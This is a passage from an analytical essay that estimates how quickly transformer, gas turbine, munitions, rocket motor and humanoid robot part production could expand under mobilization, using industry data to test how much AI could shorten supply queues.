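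A mobilizing state would need many transformers and gas turbines. AI could probably design either machine quickly, but that would speed up delivery only if design is causing the delay.

### Making a large transformer

A transformer consists mainly of copper coils around a steel core. Most large ones are custom designs because sites differ in voltage, power and available space. The times below are rough estimates for a large unit and vary considerably between factories.

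| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers calculate the core, coils and insulation, and the buyer approves the drawings | 2 to 4 months |
| Core | Workers cut thin sheets of special steel and stack them | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Winding | Workers wind insulated copper into coils, largely by hand | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Assembly | Workers lower the coils onto the core and connect them | 2 to 3 weeks |
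| Drying | A vacuum oven draws moisture out of the paper insulation | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Tanking | Workers put the unit in its steel tank, fill it with oil and let it stand | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Testing | Engineers apply voltages far above normal and measure the losses | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Transport and installation | A special rail car or trailer carries the unit, and a crew refits its outer parts | 1 to 3 months |

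Building and testing a unit takes about two to four months once the materials arrive. A unit that fails its tests can take months longer because workers have to open it and may have to rewind a coil.

A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which contains about 3 percent silicon. Mills roll and heat the steel so that its crystals line up with the magnetic field, which reduces the energy lost as heat. Few mills can make it, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer. In an emergency, designers might accept a lower grade, but the core would be heavier and lose more energy.

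Policy causes part of the difficulty with materials. *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, describes American tariffs of up to 50 percent on copper and wider duties on steel and aluminum. These raise costs for domestic transformer makers that rely on foreign electrical steel, cores and wire. Even if the government lifted the tariffs, which it could do in a day, a new production line for electrical steel would still take years.

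Small components can also hold up a large transformer. One example is bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry current through the tank wall. Trench, a German company that makes bushings and other high-voltage parts, has almost $5 billion of orders and $1.4 billion of yearly revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment*. At that rate it would need about three and a half years to fill those orders. The wait may be shorter, since some customers have booked deliveries for the 2030s and may not want them sooner.

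### Where the 128 weeks go

In a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, delivery times were 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage of a power station's output. Switchgear, which switches and protects circuits, took 44 weeks. Since 2019, demand for power transformers had grown by 119 percent and their prices by 77 percent. Demand for step-up units had grown by 274 percent and their prices by 45 percent.

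Wood Mackenzie also estimated that the supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30 percent short. If that is a share of demand, makers would deliver 70 of every 100 units that buyers wanted, and they would have to raise output by 43 percent to stop the queue from growing. The estimated shortfall was 10 percent for distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and buildings.

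To see how much time AI could save, suppose design takes 12 of the 128 weeks, building and testing 13, and transport and installation 10. The other 93 weeks, nearly three-quarters of the total, would be queue time, including any wait for steel and bushings.

| Measure | Buyer's wait | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128 weeks | |
| AI cuts design to 2 weeks | 118 to 128 weeks | No saving if engineers already do the design while the order waits |
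| Makers raise output by 43 percent | About 100 weeks | Every scarce step has to expand, and so do the suppliers |
| The government gives the order priority | About 35 weeks | Other buyers wait longer |
| Priority and AI design | About 25 weeks | The steel, copper and bushings must already be there |

Faster design on its own thus saves a buyer at most 10 weeks out of 128. Once the queue is gone, the same 10 weeks are more than a quarter of the wait. Faster design would also let a factory handle more orders if design engineers were its scarcest workers. But manufacturers are putting most of their money into plants and machinery, which suggests engineers are not the main limit.

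Working around the clock would speed up winding, assembly and testing if the factory could find the workers. AI instruction might shorten the training for winding, but workers would still have to wind the coils well by hand. Extra shifts wouldn't speed up drying because the oven already runs overnight. If each transformer spends ten days in the oven, one oven can dry about 36 a year. To dry more, the factory needs another oven or a faster process. AI might be able to speed up drying by controlling heat and pressure more precisely.

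Standard designs could save more time than fast custom ones. If a government settled on, say, five models, factories could build them in long runs, buy parts before they knew who the customer was, and send each finished unit to whichever site was ready first. A buyer taking one from stock would wait only for transport and installation, about 10 weeks in this example. But someone would have had to order the stock a couple of years earlier, and some sites would get a transformer that was larger or less efficient than they needed.

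Patrick Tarver, who owns a small brokerage called Bolt Electrical, denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He blames utilities, saying their lists of approved suppliers and layers of management keep out factories with spare capacity, and accuses the industry of exaggerating the shortage of materials to raise prices.

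Tarver sells transformers, so he has an interest in saying this, and POWER notes that his account is hard to verify. Still, some factories plausibly have much shorter queues than average. AI could help utilities find these factories, check their test records and adapt the specifications. A few buyers could save a year that way. If every buyer tried it, the spare slots would soon fill, and the average wait would fall only as much as the factories' idle capacity allowed.

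Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new North American capacity since 2023. Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, should start production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in South Boston, Virginia, should be the largest US plant for big power transformers by 2028. Hitachi is also nearly tripling the output of its factory in Varennes, Quebec. These projects suggest that a determined industry can add a lot of capacity in a few years, but hardly any in the first few months.

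### Forgings and cast blades

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and lets the hot mixture spin rows of blades. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which produces more electricity from the same fuel. These are again rough estimates, for a large turbine of an existing model whose makers and suppliers all have room:

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
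|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Engineers adapt the model to the site and its fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Forgings | Large presses shape hot metal into rotor discs, which then need heat treatment and inspection | 6 to 12 months |
| Blades | Foundries cast the blades, and other workshops drill and coat them | 4 to 9 months, alongside the forgings |
| Machining | Machine tools cut the discs and casings to size | 2 to 4 months |
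| Assembly | Workers stack and balance the rotor and fit the blades | 2 to 3 months |
| Testing and shipping | Engineers check the turbine, and a ship or heavy trailer takes it to the site | 1 to 2 months |

The steps add up to one to two years, not counting the blades, which foundries make at the same time as the forgings. Forging takes the longest. A rotor disc spins thousands of times a minute, so a hidden crack could destroy the turbine. To prevent this, the supplier has to heat and cool the metal slowly and inspect it throughout. Few companies have presses big enough for the largest discs, and a press takes years to build, as the Air Force found in the 1950s.

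The gas turbine blades nearest the flame work in gas hotter than the melting point of their alloy. They survive because air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface. To make one, a foundry forms a ceramic core in the shape of the channels and molds wax around it. Workers dip the wax in ceramic slurry many times to build a shell, then melt the wax out. They pour nickel alloy into the shell under vacuum and cool it slowly from one end, so that the crystals grow along the blade or the whole blade becomes a single crystal. Then they dissolve the core and check the blade with X-rays.

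Many castings fail inspection, so AI could add capacity by raising the share that pass. Suppose a foundry casts 1,000 blades a month and 700 pass. If AI found better pouring temperatures and cooling rates, and 900 passed, the foundry would deliver 29 percent more blades from the same furnaces. Engineers would have to test each change on real castings, which take weeks to make, and it is unclear how much the best foundries can still improve.

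### Counting the turbine slots

In July 2026, GE Vernova (2026) had 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines under contract. The company could make 20 GW a year and planned to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output stayed at 20 GW, the queue formula would give:

116 / 20 = 5.8 years

By the end of September the total had reached 122 GW, and the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). At constant output, 122 GW would take 6.1 years to produce. But the company plans to raise output, so the date of the next free slot depends on how much it makes each year. The figures for 2027 and 2029 below are interpolations between its targets.

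| Period | Planned output | Total since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW (interpolated) | 27 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 51 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW (interpolated) | 78 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 108 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 138 GW |

The factories would have made 108 GW by the end of 2030 and reach 122 GW in about June 2031, after 4.7 years. The planned expansion shortens the wait by 1.4 years. If contracts reach 130 GW by the end of 2026, they will fill all the slots through 2030 and 27 of the 30 GW planned for 2031. This is consistent with the company's July forecast, which assumed a slightly smaller total and had slots mostly sold out through 2030 and more than half sold for 2031. A few earlier slots may still be free because some customers have chosen later dates.

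The calculation depends on GE Vernova reaching its targets. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, but shipments seem to have picked up since then. The company began the year with 83 GW under contract and signed another 52 GW in nine months, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian news report. Since 122 GW were left at the end of that period, it must have shipped about 13 GW. Scott Strazik, its chief executive, had put first-quarter shipments at about 4 GW, which leaves roughly 6 GW for the third quarter, slightly more than the 5 GW a quarter the company had promised.

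The 116 GW in July consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations. GE Vernova (2026) said at a conference in March that reservation holders have often paid 20 to 25 percent of the contract price but may not yet have a site, a builder or a fuel supply. If every reservation holder withdrew, the firm orders would still keep the factories busy until about November 2028, and a buyer in July 2026 would have waited a little over two years instead of more than four and a half. Deposits that large make mass withdrawal unlikely unless demand for electricity collapses.

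Buyers are paying more as the queue grows. BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton, quoted in Utility Dive (2026), estimated recent prices at about $790 per kilowatt for heavy-duty turbines and $950 for the largest models with combined-cycle equipment. ServerNews reports that the company's average price per kilowatt should be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Part of this increase comes from customers buying more small turbines based on aircraft engines, which cost about $1,800 per kilowatt.

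### Why the makers expand slowly

The planned growth from 20 GW in 2026 to 30 GW in 2030 means doubling in almost seven years. American machine tool deliveries doubled about every year from 1939 to 1942, and even the number of the scarcest tools doubled in a year and a half to two years. Turbines are harder to make than most machine tools, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Much of the expansion adds machines and people to existing plants. In January, GE Vernova (2026) reported that it had installed over 200 new machines and hired nearly 1,000 production workers in 2025, and planned to add another 200 machines and over 500 workers in 2026. About 325 of the machines were running by mid-2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). GE Vernova (2025) also told investors that a new labor contract lets it schedule normal weekend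 shifts in return for higher pay. Running seven days a week instead of five could increase a machine's hours by up to 40 percent if it had been idle every weekend, but machines that already ran all weekend would gain no hours.

Turbine makers have good reasons to be careful about adding capacity. Around 2000, American power companies ordered far more gas turbines than they turned out to need. Wholesale electricity prices then fell, the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and many buyers canceled their orders or put new turbines into storage. Demand fell short of the makers' expectations again in the 2010s, and Turbomachinery Magazine says the industry had too much capacity for much of the past decade. A factory that opens in 2030 has to earn back its cost over the following decades, so a five-year queue of orders does not guarantee a profit.

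GE Vernova's plans suggest that caution has slowed its expansion at least as much as physical limits have. Utility Dive reported that Strazik at first saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year. The company raised its target to 24 GW in December 2025 and to 30 GW in July 2026 as orders came in. Most of the extra output is to come from its existing buildings, so it could presumably have started sooner. It also had money to invest. In the first half of 2026, it returned about $4 billion to shareholders and spent $1.4 billion on research, plants and equipment.

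A company with rising prices and a full order book may also have little reason to hurry, because extra supply would lower the price of everything it sells. Fear of a slump would lead it to hold back too, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. That fear is at least reasonable. Strazik told analysts in July that he needed more time before he could say when customers would sign for 2032. Sutton took this as a possible sign that momentum was peaking and said "the jury's out" on the 30 GW plan.

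A state guarantee could remove most of the fear that demand will fall. A government could promise to buy an extra 10 GW of turbines a year for five years if nobody else did. At $790 per kilowatt, it would risk at most $7.9 billion a year, or about $40 billion in total, and would own the turbines. If private demand held up, it would pay nothing. The guarantee would also have to cover the forges and foundries, because a turbine maker that doubled its assembly halls would still need discs and blades from them. The 1951 pool orders for machine tools worked similarly.

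Even growth at wartime speed would not clear the queue quickly. If turbine output doubled every two years from 20 GW in 2026, factories would make about 28 GW in 2027, 40 GW in 2028 and 57 GW in 2029. They would finish the 122 GW in about November 2029, after a little over three years instead of 4.7. Guarantees and determination could shorten the wait by perhaps a year and a half. The first two years would change very little, because most of the early output comes from capacity that exists today.

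AI might speed up the expansion. Strazik expects automation to raise factory output sooner than his staff have calculated, and AI to let the gas business grow much faster than its number of engineers. He did not expect the financial gains to become material until 2028. These are the hopes of a chief executive talking to investors, and they concern AI well short of AGI, but they are some evidence that better software can increase turbine output from existing factories.

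### Jumping the queue

Under the Defense Production Act, the United States can require companies to fill its orders first, so it would not have to wait for the queue to clear. It could get its first turbines within months by taking units that are nearly finished. If it took 5 GW of the 22 GW that GE Vernova plans for 2027, every later buyer would wait two to three months longer. Many of the delayed buyers would be foreign, since the company's gas customers come from 26 countries, and some of those countries would be allies with plans of their own.

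A turbine cannot generate electricity until the rest of the power station is ready. Strazik said in March that heavy-duty turbines arrive after roughly three years but that customers cannot commission them for five. In December he had said that permits, construction and fuel supply take time. For many customers, then, getting the turbine two years sooner would not bring the opening date forward unless the builders also worked faster.

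The gap between delivery and commissioning also means many turbines have left the factory but are not yet running. If the gap is typically two years and the company ships 15 GW a year, slightly less than its 2026 pace, about 30 GW would be waiting worldwide, presumably most of it in half-built plants. A government could send electricians, pipefitters and missing parts to the American plants closest to completion, much as officials in 1952 should have completed one engine line before tooling the next. This would probably produce power sooner than any increase in turbine output.

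A government could therefore bypass today's queues for its own most urgent plants, but not for the whole economy. Binder's four-year estimate for doubling electricity output does not include these queues.

### Smaller turbines, engines and batteries

Customers who can't wait for large turbines already buy smaller ones. Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines attached to generators, and usually produce 30 to 60 megawatts (MW). They start quickly and need less construction, but at Sutton's prices they cost about twice as much per kilowatt as the largest turbines with combined-cycle equipment. They also burn about 50% more fuel for the same electricity. This would matter much less to a government that needs shells next year than to a power company that plans to run a plant for 20 years.

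A queue is developing for this substitute too. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines and shipped 16. Heavy demand from a mobilizing state would lengthen the queue.

Manufacturers can also trade efficiency for speed by making older models. GE Vernova is adding 2 GW a year at its factory in Belfort, France, by making turbines of about 90 MW, a mature design it has built more than 1,000 times. These turbines are less efficient than the newest ones, but the factory needed no new investment to make them. The added output is a tenth of the company's yearly total, and about as much as it expects to gain from its expansion in Greenville, South Carolina.

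Piston engines of around 10 MW are quicker to get than large turbines. According to Strazik, some data centers buy them to start operating sooner and intend to keep them as backup once the turbines arrive. Replacing one gigawatt of turbines takes 100 engines, along with a lot of wiring and maintenance. But manufacturers can build engines in series, and a plant can start with the first ten while it waits for the rest. For a munitions factory that needs 50 MW, five or six engines would probably be a better choice than waiting for a large turbine.

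Batteries can reduce the need for new power stations by storing spare electricity for hours of peak demand. Suppose a region's power stations run at full capacity for four hours every evening and have plenty to spare at other times. A new arms plant needs 500 MW around the clock. Without batteries, the region would need another 500 MW of generation to cover those four hours. A battery that stores 2,000 megawatt-hours could cover them instead, allowing the plant to open without a new power station. Recharging the battery over the other 20 hours would take a little over 100 MW. This doesn't work where spare capacity is missing on winter nights or for days at a time, and the battery still needs transformers.

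### Repairs, spares and imports

Transformers are harder to substitute. Solid-state transformers use power electronics in place of most of the steel and copper, and GE Vernova planned to deliver its first prototype to a large cloud company in late 2026. The prototype handles 5 MW, so replacing a single 300 MW transformer would take 60 of them. Solid-state transformers may become useful inside data centers and factories well before they can connect a power station to the grid.

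Repair shops can rewind a failed transformer and reuse its core and tank, which saves scarce steel but still takes skilled winders and time in a drying oven. Utilities also keep spares, and closed plants have transformers that could be used elsewhere if the voltages match. A search for these units may not find enough, since the federal search for surplus machine tools in 1952 met only a small part of the need. AI with access to utilities' records would speed up the search and could identify mismatched units that would work with small changes.

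Postponing replacements might free more equipment. Over half of America's distribution transformers, roughly 40 million, have passed their expected service life, according to Wood Mackenzie. Utilities could run them until they fail and send the replacements to factories instead. If replacements make up more than a tenth of orders, postponing them all would close the 10 percent shortfall in distribution units. Utilities could also use AI to monitor old transformers for signs of trouble and replace only the worst. Postponement would cause more local blackouts, and utilities would still have to replace the old transformers after the war.

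Imported transformers could help sooner than new American factories. Until early 2026, a joint venture called Prolec had the exclusive right to sell its parent companies' transformers in North America. GE Vernova owned half of Prolec, so this contract, rather than any physical shortage, kept it from supplying American customers from its own plants in countries such as Turkey and Indonesia. After buying the rest of Prolec, GE Vernova took $800 million of American orders for its foreign factories in the first half of 2026. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, warned that those factories also have limited free production slots, and he expected more of the revenue to come in 2028 than in 2027.

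Imports are also the substitute that a war is most likely to cut off. American rules already discourage Chinese-linked transformers in projects that rely on federal incentives, and a conflict with China would presumably end that supply. The supply of aeroderivative turbines is also vulnerable in a war, because they use the same kind of cast blades as military jet engines. A government that ordered hundreds of them to power its arms plants would compete with its own air force for foundry capacity.

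## Precision parts for weapons and robots

Jet engines and missiles depend on small firms that the final buyer may never have heard of. The Department of Defense estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods. According to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), the government's main purchasing database provides little information about where those goods come from. Robots also need precision parts, such as gears and screws. If these are as hard to get as parts for missiles, robot production would at first be limited by the same kind of shortages that some forecasters expect robots to end.

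### Artillery shells

A shortage of one part can delay production of even a simple weapon. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026, output had reached 36,000 a month. If the increase began at the end of 2022, output doubled roughly every two and a half years.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026) explains the shortfall in 155 mm ammunition production. One factory makes the metal body of a shell and another packs it with explosive. The supply of bodies limits production, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026).

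| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |

The bodies total 46,000, more than the 36,000 finished shells, so the two figures evidently don't measure quite the same thing. The Army also hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Without Mesquite, it would have only 71,000 bodies to fill, even if the other three plants met their goals.

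The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and was supposed to save time. The contractor, General Dynamics, bought equipment for making the M107, a 1958 shell, and tried to adapt the equipment to make the newer M795. Army officials accepted the risk because the equipment was already available, although nobody had shown that it could meet American specifications. The plant opened in 2024 and by March 2026 had not made one acceptable shell body. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that the Army now plans on 20,000 a month from Mesquite and hopes other suppliers will make another 9,000 by December 2028.

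This failure suggests that machines of the right general kind may be unable to make a slightly different product, which is a problem for AI 2027's plan to convert factories within months. A single case can't settle whether conversion works, though. General Dynamics also runs the Wilkes-Barre plant, which met its goal, so somebody in the company knew how to make the part. Good AI engineers might have spotted the mismatch in 2022, and the Army could then have ordered suitable machines three years earlier, but it would still have had to wait for them.

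### Rocket motors

Missiles take longer to make than shells. CSIS puts manufacturing lead times for critical weapons at about two to more than four years, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Interceptors for the Patriot and THAAD air and missile defense systems are among the scarcest. Such missiles use solid rocket motors, each a strong case full of rubbery propellant, with an igniter to start it and a nozzle to direct the exhaust.

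The United States had six makers of solid rocket motors in 1995 and two by 2017, both of which have since been bought, by Northrop Grumman and L3Harris. One motor maker estimated that its suppliers had fallen from about 5,000 to 1,000 over 20 years, according to GAO's *Solid Rocket Motors*. Most of the figures below come from Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026).

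| Part or ingredient | American suppliers | Time needed | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete motors | Two main makers, with several firms trying to enter | Varies by motor | Northrop plans to double output in four years |
| Ammonium perchlorate, which supplies oxygen | One | Up to a year for propellants in general | The maker announced a $100 million investment in 2025 |
| HTPB-45M, a binder that holds propellant together | A second is preparing to start | 18 to 24 months to qualify and start production | Waiting for $15 million from the government |
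| Nozzles | Few | 7 to 10 months for some types | One supplier's capacity rose by 350 percent |

New rocket motor makers do little to help if they all need the same nozzles, because a new motor factory doesn't increase the supply of nozzles. The chief executive of L3Harris, who has an interest in discouraging competitors, said that a third or fourth maker would call his existing suppliers and have to wait behind L3Harris.

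Some of these shortages seem to ease quickly once somebody pays for equipment. After L3Harris invested in tooling at a supplier of motor cases, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its earlier level. That is far more than the American machine tool industry managed in any year. L3Harris did not give the starting number, though, and an increase from two cases a month to 22 would yield the same percentage. The result is good evidence that a lack of tooling was limiting that supplier's output, but weak evidence about how fast the whole industry could grow.

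Other delays are due to money. Helicon Chemical, a small firm that wants to become the second supplier of the binder, was waiting for its government contract when a budget dispute in Washington halted the process. Each month without funds pushed its start date back by a month. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has made nine investments in rocket motor supply since December 2024, totaling $191 million.

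Northrop says the industry has plenty of room to expand but needs longer contracts to justify the investment, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. Rumbaugh and Karako's *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense* also lists the cycle of rising and falling demand among the main obstacles and multiyear contracts among the remedies. Three firms that sell missiles or rocket motors helped pay for that report. Still, machine tool builders had a similar fear about demand in 1950.

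### Why a new supplier takes so long to qualify

A second supplier with the right machines may still be unable to sell its parts for a year or two, because the buyer has to qualify them first. Qualification means showing that the part works in the weapon and that the supplier can make it the same way every time.

Changing the supplier of one propellant ingredient can force a rocket motor maker to adjust its formula, according to Andy Davis, an engineer at the Norwegian rocket maker Nammo. A formula contains perhaps 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients. If the firm that makes the aluminum powder closes and the replacement powder has slightly finer grains, the propellant may burn faster, and the higher pressure could burst the case. After adjusting the formula, the motor maker has to qualify the propellant again, then possibly the motor and the whole missile. Nammo faced this problem in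 2025, when it discovered that the only supplier of another ingredient was going out of business.

Testing takes so long partly because rare faults are hard to rule out. If a fraction p of parts work, the chance that n parts in a row all pass is pⁿ. A buyer who wants 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of parts work therefore needs about 299 tests without a failure:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

Engineers fire far fewer than 299 missiles to approve a new powder. They rely on knowing that the factory hasn't changed anything, so they distrust even small changes. A government at war might accept more risk. For 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the parts work, 22 successful tests are enough. A missile that fails one time in ten may be well worth having this year, though probably not if it fails while still attached to the aircraft.

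AI could shorten this process by predicting how a new ingredient behaves, choosing the most informative tests and preparing the documents. It couldn't skip casting, curing and firing the test motors. Where officials wait months to review results, the state could decide to end that delay with or without AI.

Expert advice can also turn an existing firm into a new source. Engineers at Anduril, a defense company, noticed that one of their nozzle suppliers had machines for winding composite materials into large structures. They taught the supplier to make motor cases, and Anduril has since fired motors that use them. AI with good records of suppliers' equipment might find hundreds of such matches, though the Mesquite case suggests that some would fail.

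### Submarine castings

Submarine production shows that making more parts can do little to increase finished output. According to Defense One (2024), the number of American companies that make submarine parts has fallen from about 17,000 to some 3,500 since the Cold War, and some are the only remaining source of a particular part. The U.S. Navy has funded nearly 800 projects at suppliers since fiscal year 2018 and says their capacity has grown more than 2.5-fold, which over seven years amounts to doubling about every five years.

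A Navy official quoted in DVIDS's *Navy Leader Highlights Advanced Manufacturing’s Role in National Defense at Summit* says deliveries of parts must more than double again. In June 2025, shipyards were building Virginia-class attack submarines at a pace of one a year, half the Navy's goal. The two the Navy accepted that year were each more than three years late. Oakley (2026), in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, told Congress that the government had invested more than $10 billion in the submarine industry since 2018. Her auditors examined the 15 largest investments and found monthly monitoring documents for only three.

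Without records of what each investment achieved, officials can't easily tell whether they expanded the parts that were holding up the work. Labor is another limit. After the Navy helped fund higher wages at one shipyard, a nearby yard that builds for the Coast Guard lost several workers in two weeks.

Expanding output of large castings and forgings is as hard for submarines as for gas turbines. The Navy spent $30 million to qualify one more foundry, PRL, for a particular steel casting. It is also developing 3D printing specifications for nine combinations of material and process, which could cover more than three-quarters of the submarine components with long lead times. This could save a great deal of time later, since approving one combination helps with many parts. The printed parts would still need inspection, and the Navy has only recently made its first significant purchase of printed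 metal parts for a submarine.

### What is inside a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot contains few exotic materials, but its joints need strong parts with very little play. An electric motor turns fast with little torque, while an elbow has to turn slowly and lift a load. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the torque. If the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, the joint gets 100 times the motor's torque, minus losses to friction.

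Epoch AI says a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. They come in three main types:

| Reducer | How it works | Typical joints | World output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Small gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring | Hips and thighs | About 3 million |
| Cycloidal | A lobed disc wobbles around a ring of pins | Elbows | About 2 million |
| Strain wave | An oval plug presses a thin toothed cup against a ring | Wrists and fingers | About 12 million |

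In a strain wave gear, the cup might have 200 teeth and the ring 202. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for one turn of the joint. The cup has to bend with every turn of the plug, possibly hundreds of millions of times, without cracking. Cheap robots can have the right gear ratio and still wear out quickly.

Other joints use a screw to turn the motor's rotation into a straight push. In a ball screw, steel balls run between the screw and its nut. A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers instead, which spread the load over many more points of contact, so it suits heavily loaded legs. Its shaft, rollers and nut must match to within a few thousandths of a millimeter.

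To make these parts, workers cut the steel roughly to shape and harden it in a furnace. Heating distorts it slightly, so a grinding machine has to remove the last few hundredths of a millimeter. The inside of a roller screw's nut is especially hard to grind because the grinding wheel must fit within the hole. Makers of suitable gear grinders include Reishauer in Switzerland, Kapp Niles in Germany and Qinchuan in China, and Drake in Ohio makes thread grinders. The best-known reducer makers are Japanese. Nabtesco is strong in cycloidal gears and Harmonic Drive Systems in strain wave gears. Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive are expanding quickly. Epoch AI points out that gear makers, unlike chip makers, don't need clean rooms.

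Grinding machines contain ball screws and precision bearings. A country that put every available ball screw into robots would struggle to build the grinders that make more.

Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes a million robots a month, each robot has 10 roller screws, and each screw takes an hour on a thread grinder. The program would need 10 million grinding hours a month, or about 16,700 machines running 600 hours each. That is nearly three times the number of thread grinders in the United States in January 1945. Firms can also roll threads between hard dies or cut them after hardening. Both methods are much faster than grinding but usually less precise. If AI engineers made them good enough, the program could need far fewer grinders.

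The world makes tens of billions of ordinary bearings a year, so they are no obstacle. But the main bearing of a jet engine needs exceptionally clean steel and its own qualification tests, so most bearing factories could not supply one at short notice. Cameras, batteries and wiring are also plentiful. Torque sensors, which measure how hard a joint is pushing, and precise encoders, which measure its angle, would run short if production reached somewhat more than a million robots a year.

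### Magnets

The motors in robots and missiles need strong, light magnets, which firms usually make from neodymium, iron and boron. Some also contain dysprosium or terbium so they keep working when hot. A factory grinds the alloy to powder, presses it in a magnetic field so the grains line up, and bakes it into a solid block. China makes the great majority of these magnets and refines most of the metals in them.

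American weapons makers have already had trouble with this dependence. Lockheed Martin found prohibited Chinese magnets in the supply chain of its F-35 fighter and reported them in 2023 and 2024. Production then stopped for several months while the Defense Department looked for other suppliers, according to Defense News' *US defense industry vulnerable to China, government watchdog warns* (2025). A legal rule caused that stoppage, and the government could have waived the rule in a day, but a waiver would not help if China refused to sell magnets in a crisis.

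Robots would need far more magnets than fighters do. Assuming 3 kilograms of magnets per robot, 12 million robots a year would need 36,000 tons. Designers could use motors without rare earths, but these are generally heavier for the same force, and a robot has to carry its own motors. The extra weight would matter less for a robot bolted to the floor.

### What Epoch AI's forecasts mean

Today's robot makers need few of these parts. Epoch AI estimates that they built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while the world's reducers could have supplied about 500,000. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reaches a similar conclusion by counting one humanoid as about four industrial arms. Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility, told the magazine that demand was the bigger problem. But McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar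 wins* describes suppliers of many critical parts as still at an early stage for large-scale production. These views are compatible because McKinsey's concern is the millions of robots that would come after the next few hundred thousand.

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimates that if robots suddenly became very useful, reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. That range is based only on the supply of reducers, and Epoch's forecast of actual production is lower. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. It thinks more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

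The study also projects that, after a surge in demand, output of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months. At the growth rates seen between 2022 and 2025, output doubles about every eight years for arms, every 3.5 years for wheeled robots and every 2.7 years for drones. Humanoid output doubled every six months, but it started from a tiny base and the robots were mostly for research and marketing.

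To get the faster figures, Epoch looked at sudden increases in production, mainly in wartime. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Wheeled robots, for example, now grow 1.22-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.4 gives:

1.22 × 1.4 = 1.71 times a year

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 1.71 = 15.5 months

One of the cases is American and European artillery shell production, which Epoch says went from no growth to growing 1.7-fold a year. The inspector general's figures imply that American output alone grew only about 1.3-fold a year. After a surge in demand, output can grow more slowly than a historical average suggests.

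The two forecasts are consistent because they start from different bases. Epoch assumes that makers will be building about 200,000 humanoids a year when the surge begins. To reach 5 to 15 million three years later, output would have to double every six to eight months, much faster than every 10 to 16 months. Reducers start from a far larger base, and a 10- to 30-fold increase from spring 2026 to the end of 2030 means doubling every 11 to 17 months. Even the slower pace is about as fast as the wartime growth in the number of American thread grinders.

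Epoch assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build other robots. It is therefore forecasting what people could do with a strong motive, and its figures can't by themselves refute a scenario in which superintelligence plans the expansion.

### A million robots a month

In AI 2027, the special economic zones are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028, about half a year after the buildup starts. Epoch's parts list for a low- to mid-range humanoid includes 6 planetary reducers and 4 cycloidal ones, and its output figures imply 12 strain wave gears. Making a million such robots a month would take 22 million reducers a month, and the world now makes about 1.4 million.

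| Part | Humanoids a year that present output could supply | Growth needed for 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 12 times |
| Torque sensors and precise encoders | 1.25 million | 9.6 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4.8 times |
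| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6 times |

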